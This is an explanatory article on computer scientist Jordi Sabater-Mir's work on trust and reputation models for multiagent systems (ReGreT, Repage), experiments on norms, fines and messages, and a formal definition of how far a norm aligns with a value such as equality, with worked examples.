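# Jordi Sabater-Mir on reputation, norms and formal value alignment in multiagent systems

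## Sabater-Mir's career and the study of trust among software agents

Jordi Sabater-Mir is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. He works on computational models of trust and reputation, which are procedures that let a program estimate how other programs or people will behave and choose which of them to deal with. He and four co-authors also wrote "Value alignment: a formal approach", a 2019 workshop paper that defines how far a rule serves a value such as equality. Both lines of work belong to the study of multiagent systems and address the same problem of how independent agents can behave in an orderly way when nobody controls them all.

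### Order in an open system

In this field, an agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions, and a multiagent system is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment. In an online market, for example, human and automated buyers and sellers each pursue their own ends, and the company that runs the site does not decide what they do. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, call such a system open when the agents' intentions are unknown. A buyer who pays in advance cannot inspect the seller's software or mind to find out whether the goods will arrive.

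Suppose the buyer wants a used camera. The buyer's trust in a seller is an expectation about how the seller will behave, which the buyer uses to decide whether to pay. The seller's reputation is an opinion that draws on what other people have experienced or said, though Sabater-Mir's two main models, ReGreT and Repage, define reputation differently. A norm is a rule that governs behaviour, for instance that a seller must ship within three days of payment. The site may write the norm down, or traders may just expect it of each other.

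Sabater-Mir and his former doctoral student Pinyol describe three ways to protect honest agents in such a market. The first is security. Digital signatures and encryption let the buyer check that a message came from the seller and that nobody altered it, but not whether the camera works. The second is institutional. A central authority watches what agents do, decides which actions to allow, forbid or require, and punishes those who break the rules. This gives a great deal of control, but it needs a central hub and covers only the outward form of a transaction. An authority can establish that a parcel left late, but it is much less able to judge whether the deal was good, because that depends on what the buyer wanted, and a scratched camera that suits a student may disappoint a collector.

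The third way is social and includes trust and reputation. Agents punish bad behaviour themselves, most simply by refusing to deal with the offender again. This requires no hub, but each agent has to do more work. It must evaluate other agents, use those evaluations to choose partners, share them, and judge the evaluations it hears.

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir regard the three approaches as complementary. In the camera market, for example, a bad reputation only hurts a seller who cannot drop it by opening a new account, so the social approach depends on the security approach to tie sellers to fixed identities. Norms also involve more than one approach. In their review, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir place explicit permissions and prohibitions under the institutional approach, but they also observe that agents who break norms tend to acquire bad reputations and that others then exclude them. A norm can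 therefore hold without an authority to enforce it if enough agents notice violations and report them honestly. This is a demanding condition, and much of Sabater-Mir's research deals with it.

### Career

According to the *Curriculum Vitae* of Sabater Mir (2022), he received a degree in computer engineering from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 1997, then a master's degree (1999) and a doctorate (2003) in artificial intelligence, both at IIIA-CSIC and the same university. Carles Sierra supervised the doctorate and co-wrote the first ReGreT papers and, many years later, the alignment paper. Sabater-Mir's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Jordi Sabater-Mir*, dates his thesis, *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, to 2002.

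His first research post, from 1997 to 2000, was split between a health consortium in Mataró and IIIA-CSIC. One of his early co-authored papers is about a multiagent system for monitoring prescriptions of restricted antibiotics. In a hospital, the designers can presumably specify every agent, whereas his thesis work dealt with agents that were unfamiliar with each other.

In July 2003 he went to Rome to join the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies of the Italian National Research Council (ISTC-CNR), first as a visiting researcher and then, from November 2003 to October 2005, as a Marie Curie fellow. *Jordi Sabater Mir*, a profile on the website of the institute's social simulation laboratory (LABSS), also lists the fellowship. In these years he began to publish with Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci, and their collaboration led to Repage. Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book *Reputation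 in Artificial Societies* treats reputation as a means of social control.

After a few months as a lecturer in Lleida, he returned to IIIA-CSIC in February 2006 on a Ramón y Cajal contract, a Spanish research fellowship, and he has held a tenured post there since July 2008. From 2006 to 2009 he led the institute's part in eRep, a European project that aimed to give guidelines for designing and using reputation technology. IIIA-CSIC lists three past doctoral students, and their joint papers with him cover the main topics of his next decade of work. Isaac Pinyol worked on how an agent reasons with reputation, Daniel Villatoro on how norms and conventions arise, and Andrew Koster on what he, Sabater-Mir and Marco Schorlemmer called "trust alignment". This is the problem of making sense of another agent's trust judgements when that agent judges by different criteria, and it is not directly connected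 with the alignment of AI systems with human values.

The first project in Sabater-Mir's record to address values was CIMBVAL, which ran in Spain from 2018 to 2020 and focused on building values into the coordination of "hybrid social networks". Nardine Osman, another co-author of the alignment paper, coordinated it. Sabater-Mir's own projects had meanwhile turned towards simulation, and from 2021 he coordinated RHYMAS, which develops agent-based simulations for emergency training.

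His recent publications listed on dblp cover varied topics. A 2025 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, with Alejandra López de Aberasturi-Gómez and Sierra, models teamwork with multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A paper with Israel Puerta Merino combines a large language model with an automated planner to drive non-player characters, the computer-controlled characters in a game or simulation. He returned to values in a December 2025 preprint with Osman and Manel Rodriguez-Soto on teaching firefighters their organisation's values through simulated exercises.

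Sabater-Mir does not appear to have spoken publicly about the risks of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it. Searches of the Spanish and Catalan press, at least, turned up no such interview. His views have to be inferred from technical work, nearly all of which he wrote with others, so any position it takes belongs to the whole group. (The full title of eRep includes the word "e-Governance", but its subject was reputation technology.) Perhaps the closest thing to a general position is the argument about the three approaches, which holds that a central authority can police the form of an interaction but not its quality.

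A 2026 IIIA-CSIC call for research scholarships reflects a similar view. It offers a project under Sabater-Mir's supervision that would turn the RHYMAS platform into a casual multiplayer game. The game would record how people queue, hold group conversations and keep their distance from one another, so that robots and avatars could learn from the data. The call's premise is that humanoid robots can now walk and lift but still struggle with the "unwritten rules" of social life. It focuses on the social skills artificial agents lack and contains little about the dangers they pose.

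### The 2005 review of trust models

By the early 2000s researchers had proposed many models of trust and reputation, often with incompatible vocabularies. In 2005 Sabater-Mir and Sierra published a survey of them, "Review on computational trust and reputation models". Its classification, which sorts models along six dimensions, became one of the most used in the field.

The first is the conceptual basis. Cognitive models build trust out of beliefs and their strengths, while numerical models compute a score without explicitly representing what the agent believes or wants.

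An agent may get information about another agent from their own dealings, from watching that agent deal with others, from witnesses, or from analysing social relations, such as who does business with whom. If none of these is available, it may judge a newcomer by the group to which the newcomer belongs. The review calls this prejudice, without the usual negative sense.

Visibility is whether a model gives each agent a single public score or has each observer form a private estimate. Granularity is whether a model separates judgements about different contexts or merges them. For example, one may trust a person to drive a car but not to play football well.

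The fifth dimension is the assumption about lying, which has three levels. At level 0, witnesses are honest but may be mistaken. At level 1, they may hide or bias information but never lie outright. At level 2, they may lie. The last dimension is the kind of information agents exchange, either yes-or-no verdicts or graded measures.

eBay's feedback system, as it worked at the time, sits at the simple end. It was numerical, it used only witness reports, its scores were public, it made no distinction of context, and it assumed honest raters. Each buyer gave +1, 0 or −1, and the seller's reputation was the sum. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir point out the obvious weakness, which is that old ratings count for ever. A seller with a thousand positive ratings who then cheats twenty buyers still shows a score of 980. Sporas, a system that Giorgos Zacharia introduced in 1999, counts only recent ratings. It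 also makes the scores of highly rated users move in small steps, however, so a well-regarded seller who turns dishonest may still fall rather slowly.

Stephen Marsh's model of 1994, one of the earliest, is numerical too but otherwise very different. It uses only the agent's own experience, its values are private, and it takes account of context. The trust of agent x in agent y in a situation α is the product

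T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y)

where U is what x stands to gain from the situation, I is how important the situation is to x, and T̂ is an estimate of x's general trust in y, which x can take as the mean, the maximum or the minimum of its past experiences with y. With a gain of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a general trust of 0.9, the result is 0.36, and x goes ahead if this exceeds a threshold. Since greater importance raises the product, any extra caution about important deals has to come in through the threshold. Lying witnesses cannot mislead such an agent, because it has no witnesses. The price is that it knows nothing in particular about a seller it has never met.

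In the cognitive model, developed by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone in 1998, trust is a mental state made up of a goal and several beliefs. The buyer wants the camera and believes that the seller can supply it, that the seller will supply it, and that the buyer depends on the seller for it. An agent built this way could explain a refusal by stating whether it distrusts the seller's competence or willingness, a difference that a single score hides. But the model does not cover how the agent comes to have these beliefs.

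The classification, which Pinyol and Sabater-Mir reprint with newer models added, reveals gaps in the field. Of the thirteen models in the original, twelve were numerical. Six assumed that witnesses do not lie, which is a strange assumption for an open system. Most included no measure of how reliable their values were, and only ReGreT used social relations. It also drew on the widest range of sources and allowed for lying, context and reliability.

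This result is less impressive than it looks, because the 2005 dimensions were prepared to bring out the properties of ReGreT, as Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, who helped design ReGreT, remark in their own review. The individual entries may still be right, since whether a model allows for lying is a matter of fact, but the table is not an independent ranking. Some entries are also disputed. A 2009 survey by Tina Balke and colleagues used the same three levels of lying but placed four of the original models at a different level. It put Histos, a companion system to Sporas, at level 2, where Sabater-Mir and Sierra had put it at level 0, and it put a model by Alfarez Abdul-Rahman and Stephen Hailes at a lower level than they had.

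The 2005 dimensions left out the decision to trust. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir adopt Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition, in which trust implies a decision to rely on someone, so a model that only produces ratings is not yet a model of trust. In their example, an agent must choose between one candidate with a trust value of 0.6 and a reliability of 1, and another with a trust value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. ReGreT supplies both pairs of numbers but does not determine which candidate to choose, so it gets only a partial mark on the new dimension. Repage gets no mark. Marsh's much simpler model passes because its threshold determines what the agent does.

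The later review adds three more dimensions: whether a model represents beliefs and goals explicitly, whether it specifies how the agent computes its evaluations, and whether it applies beyond one narrow setting. Only BDI+Repage gets full marks on all four. Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues built it by extending Repage to connect it to an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. As in the 2005 survey, the people who chose the criteria had also built the model that did best on them, but this time the reviewers don't remark on it. The criteria are reasonable, and a cognitive model that an engineer can build is worth having, but experiments are needed to show how well these models work.

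## Reputation models and experiments on norms

When a buyer has had few dealings, or none, with a seller, ReGreT makes up for this with information about the groups to which the two belong. Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, the 2001 paper that introduced the model, treat reputation as an opinion that an agent forms from its own experiences and those of others. (Sabater-Mir published as Jordi Sabater at the time.)

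### How ReGreT computes a reputation

After each deal, the buyer compares the contract with what happened and records an impression. The impression consists of the two parties, the deal, the aspect being judged (such as the delivery date), the time, and a rating W from −1 (absolutely negative) to 1 (absolutely positive). The ratings are subjective, since a five-day delay may be a disaster for one buyer and hardly matter to another.

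A seller's reputation on one aspect is a mean of these ratings that gives more weight to recent ones:

R = Σ ρ_i × W_i, where ρ_i = f(t_i, t) / Σ_j f(t_j, t)

Here t is the present, t_i is the time of rating i, and f is any function that gives higher values to more recent times. A simple choice is f = t_i / t. Suppose a buyer rated a seller's deliveries 0.8 at time 2, 0.5 at time 8 and −0.4 at time 10, the present. The values of f are 0.2, 0.8 and 1, so the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the reputation is 0.08. A plain average would give less weight to the recent decline and produce 0.3.

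ReGreT also computes how reliable this value is, from the number of ratings and how closely they agree. The score for the number of ratings rises along a sine curve and reaches its maximum of 1 at what Sabater and Sierra call the intimate level of interactions. If that level is ten deals, three ratings score 0.45. Agreement is 1 minus the weighted average distance of the ratings from R, or 0.52 in this example. In the 2001 paper, reliability is a weighted average of the two scores, which is 0.49 here with equal weights.

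As a result, a single rating gets a reliability of 0.58, higher than the three ratings together, because there is no other rating to differ from it and it scores 1 for agreement. Sabater i Mir's doctoral thesis, *Trust and reputation for agent societies* (2003), multiplies the two components instead. This gives 0.16 for the single rating and 0.24 for the three, so the three ratings correctly come out as more reliable.

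Groups come in next. Let the buyer a belong to a camera club A, and the seller b to a dealers' association B. The social reputation of b is

SR = ξ_ab R(a→b) + ξ_aB R(a→B) + ξ_Ab R(A→b) + ξ_AB R(A→B)

The four terms are the buyer's experience of the seller, the buyer's experience of the association's members, the club's experience of the seller, and the club's experience of the association. The weights ξ add up to 1, and each agent sets its own. If the weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the four reputations for delivery are 0.08, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.30. This is above the 0.08 from the buyer's own experience of the seller because the other three reputations are higher.

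So far everything concerns a single aspect. To judge whether someone is a good seller overall, ReGreT uses a tree, which Sabater and Sierra call the ontological dimension of reputation. In their example "good seller" has three branches, with weights of 0.2 for delivery date, 0.2 for price and 0.6 for product quality. If our seller scores 0.30 for delivery, 0.5 for price and −0.4 for quality, the total is

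0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.08

The seller is fairly prompt and cheap but gets a slightly negative overall score because the cameras are poor. A buyer who cared equally about all three aspects would give it +0.13 based on the same ratings.

### Two early tests

The 2001 paper includes two simulations. One repeats a test that Zacharia had designed for Sporas, in which a seller builds a good name and then exploits it. On a scale from 0 to 3,000, the seller reaches a reputation of 2,400 over 66 interactions and then performs at 720 for another 134. ReGreT and Sporas reacted quickly to the change, but Amazon Auctions, which averaged all ratings, did not. Such an average would still work out to about 1,270 after all 200 interactions.

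ReGreT did well here because Sabater and Sierra set it to count only the latest 20 ratings, so after 20 bad deals the earlier good ratings no longer counted. The test shows the value of forgetting old ratings, which Sporas already did. It does not evaluate ReGreT's new parts, because the simulated market had no groups and only one aspect to rate.

The tourism test does use groups, with 36 travel agencies divided equally among four tour operators. In each of 45 interactions, the program draws three agencies at random and every traveller picks one. An "informed" traveller gives equal weight to its own experience of an agency and its experience of the other agencies under the same operator. A "novice" uses only its experience of the agency. For comparison, one traveller chooses at random and another sees the results before choosing. The informed traveller's satisfaction rose faster than the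 novice's and came closer to the best possible.

The test's design makes this result unsurprising. With 45 trips and 36 agencies, a traveller deals with each agency little more than once on average, but with each operator about eleven times. All the agencies under two of the operators are good and all those under the other two are bad, so an agency's affiliation perfectly predicts its quality. Sabater and Sierra present the test as an illustration of how to use the model, and say that more experiments are needed to establish its generality.

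### Witnesses who may be lying

The 2001 model also assumed that members of one's own group tell the truth. The thesis drops this assumption and distinguishes three kinds of reputation by where the information comes from.

Witness reputation comes from what other agents report. Agents who talk to each other often may all be repeating the same information, so the buyer looks for clusters in the network of relations and questions only their best-connected members. The buyer then estimates each witness's credibility. If it can, it compares the witness's past reports with its own later experience, counting only cases in which both agents had good grounds for their opinions. Otherwise it relies on social relations, and gives very low credibility to witnesses who cooperate closely or compete fiercely with the seller.

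Neighbourhood reputation is a judgement of the seller based on those it associates with. System reputation is a default judgement based on the seller's role or organisation, such as expecting low quality from anyone who sells for company B.

ReGreT starts with the most specific kind of reputation and gives each kind a share of the remaining weight equal to its reliability. If witness, neighbourhood and system reputation have reliabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, witness reputation gets a weight of 0.6. Neighbourhood reputation gets half of the remaining 0.4, system reputation gets half of the 0.2 left after that, and a fixed default value gets the last 0.1. The buyer's own experience is weighted in the same way, before any of these.

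Sabater i Mir defends neighbourhood reputation, a form of prejudice that judges an agent by its partners. He argues that prejudice, though blameworthy among people, can be useful among software agents, because an agent that expects to be judged this way will avoid cheats. This works only if agents can choose their partners. If one good agency worked under a bad tour operator, an informed traveller would avoid it and so never collect the ratings that could correct the mistake. Such a misjudgement would also harm people, because software sellers act for them.

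The thesis tests the use of witnesses in a simulated supply chain in which 64 manufacturers buy from 16 producers. The worst producers cheated in 75% of deals by charging the maximum price for the minimum quality. At first, all the manufacturers started without experience, and those that listened to witnesses earned less than those that relied only on their own dealings, even though nobody lied. By the time a witness had anything reliable to report, the others had learned about as much. Producers that cheated only some of the time also misled witnesses.

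Sabater i Mir then let the market run for 30 rounds, wiped the memories of ten manufacturers and followed them for another 20 rounds. Honest witnesses now helped these newcomers earn more. When the witnesses always gave false information, the newcomers did worse than if they had ignored the witnesses. A larger market with 64 producers and 256 manufacturers gave similar results. These runs left out the credibility checks, so they measure the damage lies can do, not how well ReGreT resists them.

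A further experiment added the check based on social relations. When 20% of the possible pairs of agents were competitors, listening to unchecked witnesses was already worse than listening to none, while listening to checked ones was clearly better. At 80%, so few honest witnesses remained that listening to witnesses did not help even with the check. But the simulated witnesses decided whether to lie by using the same rules that the buyers used to detect lies, and the buyers knew exactly who competed with whom. The result therefore holds for liars who behave exactly as the designer expects, and real liars have reason to behave differently.

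Sabater i Mir concluded that no fixed ranking of information sources suits every market. For example, an agent may do best to ignore reputation when direct experience is easy to get and competition is strong.

### Repage: believing a rumour and repeating it

In *Towards the next generation of computational trust and reputation models*, Sabater-Mir observed that only the simplest trust and reputation models, such as eBay's, were in real use. He blamed this partly on the simplicity of existing applications, but also criticised the models as black boxes that returned a number without the reasons behind it.

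His next model, Repage, keeps those reasons and separates two things that ReGreT mixes, image and reputation. An image is what an agent itself believes about another, for instance that a seller is honest. A reputation is what people generally say about the seller, and an agent can accept that a rumour exists without believing it. Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006) introduce the distinction in *Repage* to resolve a conflict between independence and openness to others. An agent that adopts every opinion it hears no longer judges for itself. But if agents pass on only what they believe, information soon stops spreading, as Pinyol and others found in a 2008 simulation reported by Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017) in *Reputation for Complex Societies*.

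Repage represents an evaluation as a number for the strength of the belief and five weights that add up to 1, one each for very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good. *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents* (Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a seller with the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0). If "very bad" means a product quality below 20 and "bad" means 20 to 40, the buyer expects a quality below 20 with a probability of 0.8. A single score could not distinguish a seller who is always mediocre from one who is excellent half the time and terrible otherwise.

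Repage combines evaluations by multiplying their weights level by level and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, if belief strengths are ignored, the favourable reports (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4) combine to give (0.04, 0.04, 0.08, 0.36, 0.48). This is more favourable than either report, as expected when two sources agree. An undecided report, with 0.2 at each level, does not change the result. Multiplication fails if every level has a zero in some report, so Repage first shifts each report towards the undecided one, and shifts it further if the belief behind it is weak.

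In Repage, an informer's standing affects only the strength of a report, not its content. If the buyer considers a friend one fifth bad, one fifth neutral and three fifths good as an informer, Repage multiplies the strength of the friend's reports by 0.48.

Sabater and colleagues ran the program on two small situations. In the first, an informer calls a seller very good. The buyer does not know the informer, so its picture of the seller stays almost flat. Six other agents then give their opinions of the informer, three good and three bad, so the buyer still has little basis for judging the informer. The buyer makes a low-risk purchase and is satisfied. Its image of the seller becomes positive, and its image of the informer also improves because the informer was right. ReGreT would give much the same numerical results.

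The models differ in the other situation, where the buyer makes a couple of good purchases and four informers then say that the seller has a bad reputation. Repage stores a good image alongside a bad reputation without treating them as contradictory. ReGreT does not store rumours separately, and it merges them with other agents' own opinions when it receives both. These runs illustrate how the program works but do not establish that a buyer with Repage makes better purchases, a comparison Sabater and colleagues leave to future work.

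In the first situation, the informer gained credit for being right and would have lost it for being wrong. The separation means that Repage makes no such adjustment when someone reports a rumour, since the informer has vouched only for its existence. Sabater and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to deceive others about a seller should therefore present the lie as hearsay, and that a bad reputation can spread through a population even if most people do not believe it. Repage does not specify when an agent should repeat a rumour. Pinyol and colleagues note that designers of reputation models had generally made such choices ad hoc.

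Gossip can nevertheless support norms. Giardini and colleagues describe Sim-Norm, an earlier simulation in which agents search a 10-by-10 grid for food. Some agents follow a norm against attacking any agent that is eating its own food, while others cheat. When the norm followers only remembered who had cheated them, they gained no significant advantage. When they also shared this information, they did about as well as the cheaters if the two groups were similar in size.

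### Punishment with and without a message

Gossip and blame hurt offenders and also make the rule known to everyone. Economists' experiments on punishment usually leave out this second function and allow only fines. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts et al., 2013), which Sabater-Mir co-wrote with Conte, Villatoro and others, tested whether fines work better when combined with a statement of the norm.

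The participants, 144 students at the University of Valencia, played a public goods game in fixed groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each member earns more by holding back. The rules were the same for everyone in the first and last ten rounds. In rounds 11 to 20, a third of the groups could fine one another, at a cost of 1 unit to the punisher and 3 to the person punished. Another third could send a message of the form "One should contribute X", with one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. The remaining groups could do both.

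Average contributions, in tokens out of 20, were as follows.

| Groups | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups that could both send messages and impose fines contributed the most, while groups that could only impose fines did so 5.68 times as often. As a result, groups with both options earned 31% more than the punishment-only groups over rounds 11 to 20. They were the only groups to earn significantly more in those rounds than in the first ten. Messages alone worked just as well for the first five rounds, but contributions then fell. Andrighetto and colleagues infer that people learn from the messages what to do, while the threat of a fine keeps the norm prominent in their minds.

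The advantage of having both options over punishment alone is less certain than it appears in the table. The punishment-only groups contributed about two tokens less from the start, when all groups faced identical conditions. That gap was not statistically significant, but compared with each set of groups' own first ten rounds, contributions rose by 6.2 tokens with both options and 4.4 with punishment alone. There were only twelve groups of each kind, and the difference in their contributions over rounds 11 to 20 is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048). The evidence on fines is stronger (p = 0.0004 for their frequency).

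It is also unclear whether the messages worked as norms. Each named an amount, which may only have helped the group coordinate, and the warning about consequences is as much a threat as a norm. Coordination cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation still declined in the groups that received only messages. Earlier experiments had conflicting results on combining communication with punishment. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Marco Janssen and others in which cooperation was less lasting with both than with communication alone, though its participants could talk freely and set their own fines.

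To explain the behaviour, Andrighetto and colleagues built simulated agents with two motives. An individual drive favours actions that have benefited the agent, and a normative drive grows as the agent sees others follow, state or enforce the norm. A message affects only the normative drive, while a fine affects the individual drive by changing an action's outcome, which is also how the later alignment paper represents norms. The simulation reproduced the main pattern, but once fines and messages were removed, cooperation collapsed faster than it had among the students. The match makes the explanation plausible but does not rule out others, because the modellers had built the normative drive into the agents.

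More recent work supports the idea that a punishment's meaning matters as well as its size. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished then contributed less to others. They argue that the payment obscures the punisher's motives and so weakens the signal about the norm. The groups in their experiments did not foresee this and rewarded severe punishment, at the expense of their own welfare.

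## The formal definition of value alignment

Fines and messages can get people to follow a norm, but the norm may still do harm even if everybody follows it. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to calculate how far a norm serves a value such as equality. Sabater-Mir and his four co-authors on the paper all worked at IIIA-CSIC.

The work came out of CIMBVAL, the project on values that Osman led from 2018 to 2020. Osman (2025) gives its budget as €89,298 and names the European Commission as the funder, but the paper credits the Spanish government and cites a Spanish grant number. The paper was the opening talk at RAIA (2019), a workshop on responsible AI agents held in Montreal on 14 May 2019 as part of AAMAS, the main international conference on multiagent systems. It was posted on arXiv as a preprint only in October 2021. Antoni Perelló-Moragues, then a doctoral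 student, was working on a practical side of the same problem. His thesis, *A value-based approach to agent-based simulation for policy assessment* (Perelló Moragues, 2020), translates abstract values into measurable indicators for simulations of water policy.

### Four assumptions

Sierra and colleagues distinguish three ways to give an artificial system values: write guidelines and standards for it, treat values as design requirements from the start, or prove that the system complies with them. They take the third approach, but they evaluate the norms that govern a system rather than the agents in it, whose own values may differ from those behind the norms.

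They first assume that values are cognitive. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, they treat a value as a standard in an agent's mind that refers to desirable goals and is not tied to any particular action. They also assume that the worth of a value lies in the consequences of the actions it favours. This lets a program determine which of two states of the world is better, but it also means that a procedure's fairness doesn't count unless the description of the resulting state includes it. In a footnote, they accept that this view eventually requires different values to be measurable on a common scale.

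The third assumption is that norms steer behaviour through incentives, by changing the consequences of actions. Fines fit this description easily, but messages such as "One should contribute 10" do not, even though such messages made fines more effective in the Valencia experiment.

Finally, the setting is a regulated online system with one explicit state, the same for every agent. That state changes only through permitted events and actions that comply with the rules. In the camera market, the site itself would collect the tax or block the forbidden sale. Agents could not break a norm, so they would not need to gossip about offenders. This is close to the institutional approach to order and unlike most of Sabater-Mir's earlier work, in which agents had to protect themselves.

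### Values as preferences between states

The model represents the world as a labelled transition system (S, A, T), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and T the set of transitions. In each transition, an action changes the world from one state to another. For instance, receiving a salary leads from a state in which a person has €1,000 to one in which they have €3,000.

The definition represents a value as a set of preferences between states. The value-based preference Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that indicates how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to one value. It is positive if the agent considers s′ better, negative if worse, and 0 if the agent is indifferent. For example, someone who values gender equality would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay.

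These numbers should depend only on properties of the two states relevant to the value. For equality between the sexes, equal salaries and equal parental leave are relevant, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not. Sierra and colleagues leave to future work how to measure such properties and turn the measurements into a preference, although much of the difficulty of value alignment lies in that step.

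Most decisions involve several values and several people, so the model also needs a way to combine preferences. It can combine each person's values before combining across people, or combine people's views on each value before combining across values. Both orders give the same result if every step is a plain average, but they may differ with other methods. Suppose a trading site changes how it checks identities. Ana scores the change 0.8 for security and −0.4 for privacy, while Ben scores it −0.4 for security and 0.8 for privacy. If the group averages each person's lower score, the result is −0.4 and the group opposes the change. If the group averages the scores for each value and then takes the lower average, the result is 0.2 and the group supports the change.

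### Norms and the degree of alignment

In the model, a norm is a logical formula that specifies when agents can or cannot perform an action and what the action leads to. Applying a norm changes the transitions, and possibly the states, of the original world to produce a normative world. The paper's example is a 20% income tax. Without the tax, a person with €1,000 who receives a salary of €2,000 ends up with €3,000. In the normative world, the same action leads to a state in which the person has €2,600.

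To evaluate the norm, one follows the paths through this new world. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended. The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v, for a given agent, is

Algn = Σ_p Σ_d Prf(start of step d, end of step d) / Σ_p length(p)

where p runs over all paths and d over the steps of each path. In words, it is the average preference over every step of every path. If one path has two steps that score 0.4 and −0.2, and the only other path has a single step that scores 0.1, the degree of alignment is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. A positive result means that the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative one that it is misaligned. The result is always relative to the agent whose preferences go into it, and two people may disagree about the same norm without either having made a mistake.

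Listing every path is rarely practical, and impossible if paths can be infinite. Sierra and colleagues therefore suggest Monte Carlo sampling, which means picking x paths of fixed length l at random, adding up the preferences and dividing by x × l. They also define the relative alignment of two norms as the alignment of the first minus that of the second.

### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

The paper illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players α and β separately decide to cooperate or defect. Both gain more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains more by defecting, whatever the other does. The state of the world is the pair (x, y), the total gains of α and β so far. Three norms set the tax on each round's gains. Under n0 there is no tax. Under n1, the incremental tax, a player pays nothing on a gain of 0 or 3, pays 3 on a gain of 6, and pays 5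 on a gain of 9. Under n2 both players pay a third of their gains. The gains after tax, with α's first, are as follows.

| Moves | n0 | n1 | n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

People mean different things by equality, so the paper defines four possible preferences for α. The inequality of a state is I = |x − y| / max(x, y), which ranges from 0 when the players have equal amounts to 1 when one of them has nothing. A prime marks the state after the round.

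- Strict equality: Prf = I − I′
- Equality provided α's own gain is not lower: Prf = (1 − I′) × (x′ − x) / max(x′, x)
- Personal gain provided equality is not lower: Prf = (x′ − x) / 2max(x′, x) − (y′ − y) / 2max(y′, y)
- Personal gain regardless of equality: Prf = (x′ − x) / max(x′, x)

The last of these is not a version of equality at all, though it is useful as a contrast.

The paper reports rankings, not scores, but the scores for one case can be worked out by hand. Suppose that α always cooperates, that β defects in five of ten rounds, and that both start with nothing. Without tax, α ends with 30 and β with 75, so the final inequality is 45/75 = 0.60. Under n1 they end with 15 and 35, and the inequality is 0.571. Under n2 they end with 20 and 50, and the inequality is again 0.60, because a tax that takes the same share of every gain leaves the ratio between the players unchanged. The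 starting inequality is 0, so with strict equality the total preference over the ten rounds is the negative of the final inequality. Dividing by ten gives −0.060 for n0, −0.057 for n1 and −0.060 for n2, so the incremental tax, n1, scores best by 0.003.

Sierra and colleagues ran the calculation with 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds each. In each case below, one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. Here > means "better aligned than" and = means "equally aligned".

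| α's preference | α always cooperates | α always defects | β always cooperates | β always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 |
| Equality, own gain not lower | all tie | all tie | all tie | n1 > n0 = n2 |
| Gain, equality not lower | all tie | all tie | all tie | n1 > n0 = n2 |
| Gain regardless of equality | n0 > n2 > n1 | misprinted | all tie | n0 = n1 > n2 |

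A strict supporter of equality always prefers the incremental tax. Those who hold the two moderate positions prefer it only when β always defects and so tends to get ahead of α. When both players choose at random, the paper reports that all three norms tie for every preference.

The result for strict equality makes sense, since the incremental tax cuts the largest gain from 9 to 4 and leaves the smallest ones alone. But the score does not reflect the players' combined total, which taxes reduce because the game does not return the revenue to anyone. In the case worked out above, the players finish with 105 between them under n0, 70 under n2 and 50 under n1. A fuller evaluation would have to include prosperity as a second value, and would then depend on the method for combining values.

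### How well the definition works

The paper does not contain the checks that follow, which apply its formulas to small cases by hand.

With strict equality, each step contributes the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so over a whole path only the first and last states affect the total. Suppose α gains 9 and β nothing in the first round, and the reverse happens in the second. The players go from (0, 0) to (9, 0) to (9, 9), and the two steps score −1 and +1. The total is 0, the same as if the players had been level throughout. This hardly matters in a game, but a norm that left half a population destitute for years before a recovery would get the same score as one that never did. Sierra and colleagues mention that some people may prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, and suggest that the variance of the preferences could be taken into account.

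Since the total depends only on the endpoints, dividing it by the number of steps also makes long games look harmless. If β keeps defecting in half the rounds, inequality without the tax is still 0.60 after 100 rounds, but the alignment has risen from −0.060 to −0.006. The score therefore means little by itself, though it can be used to compare two norms over the same number of rounds.

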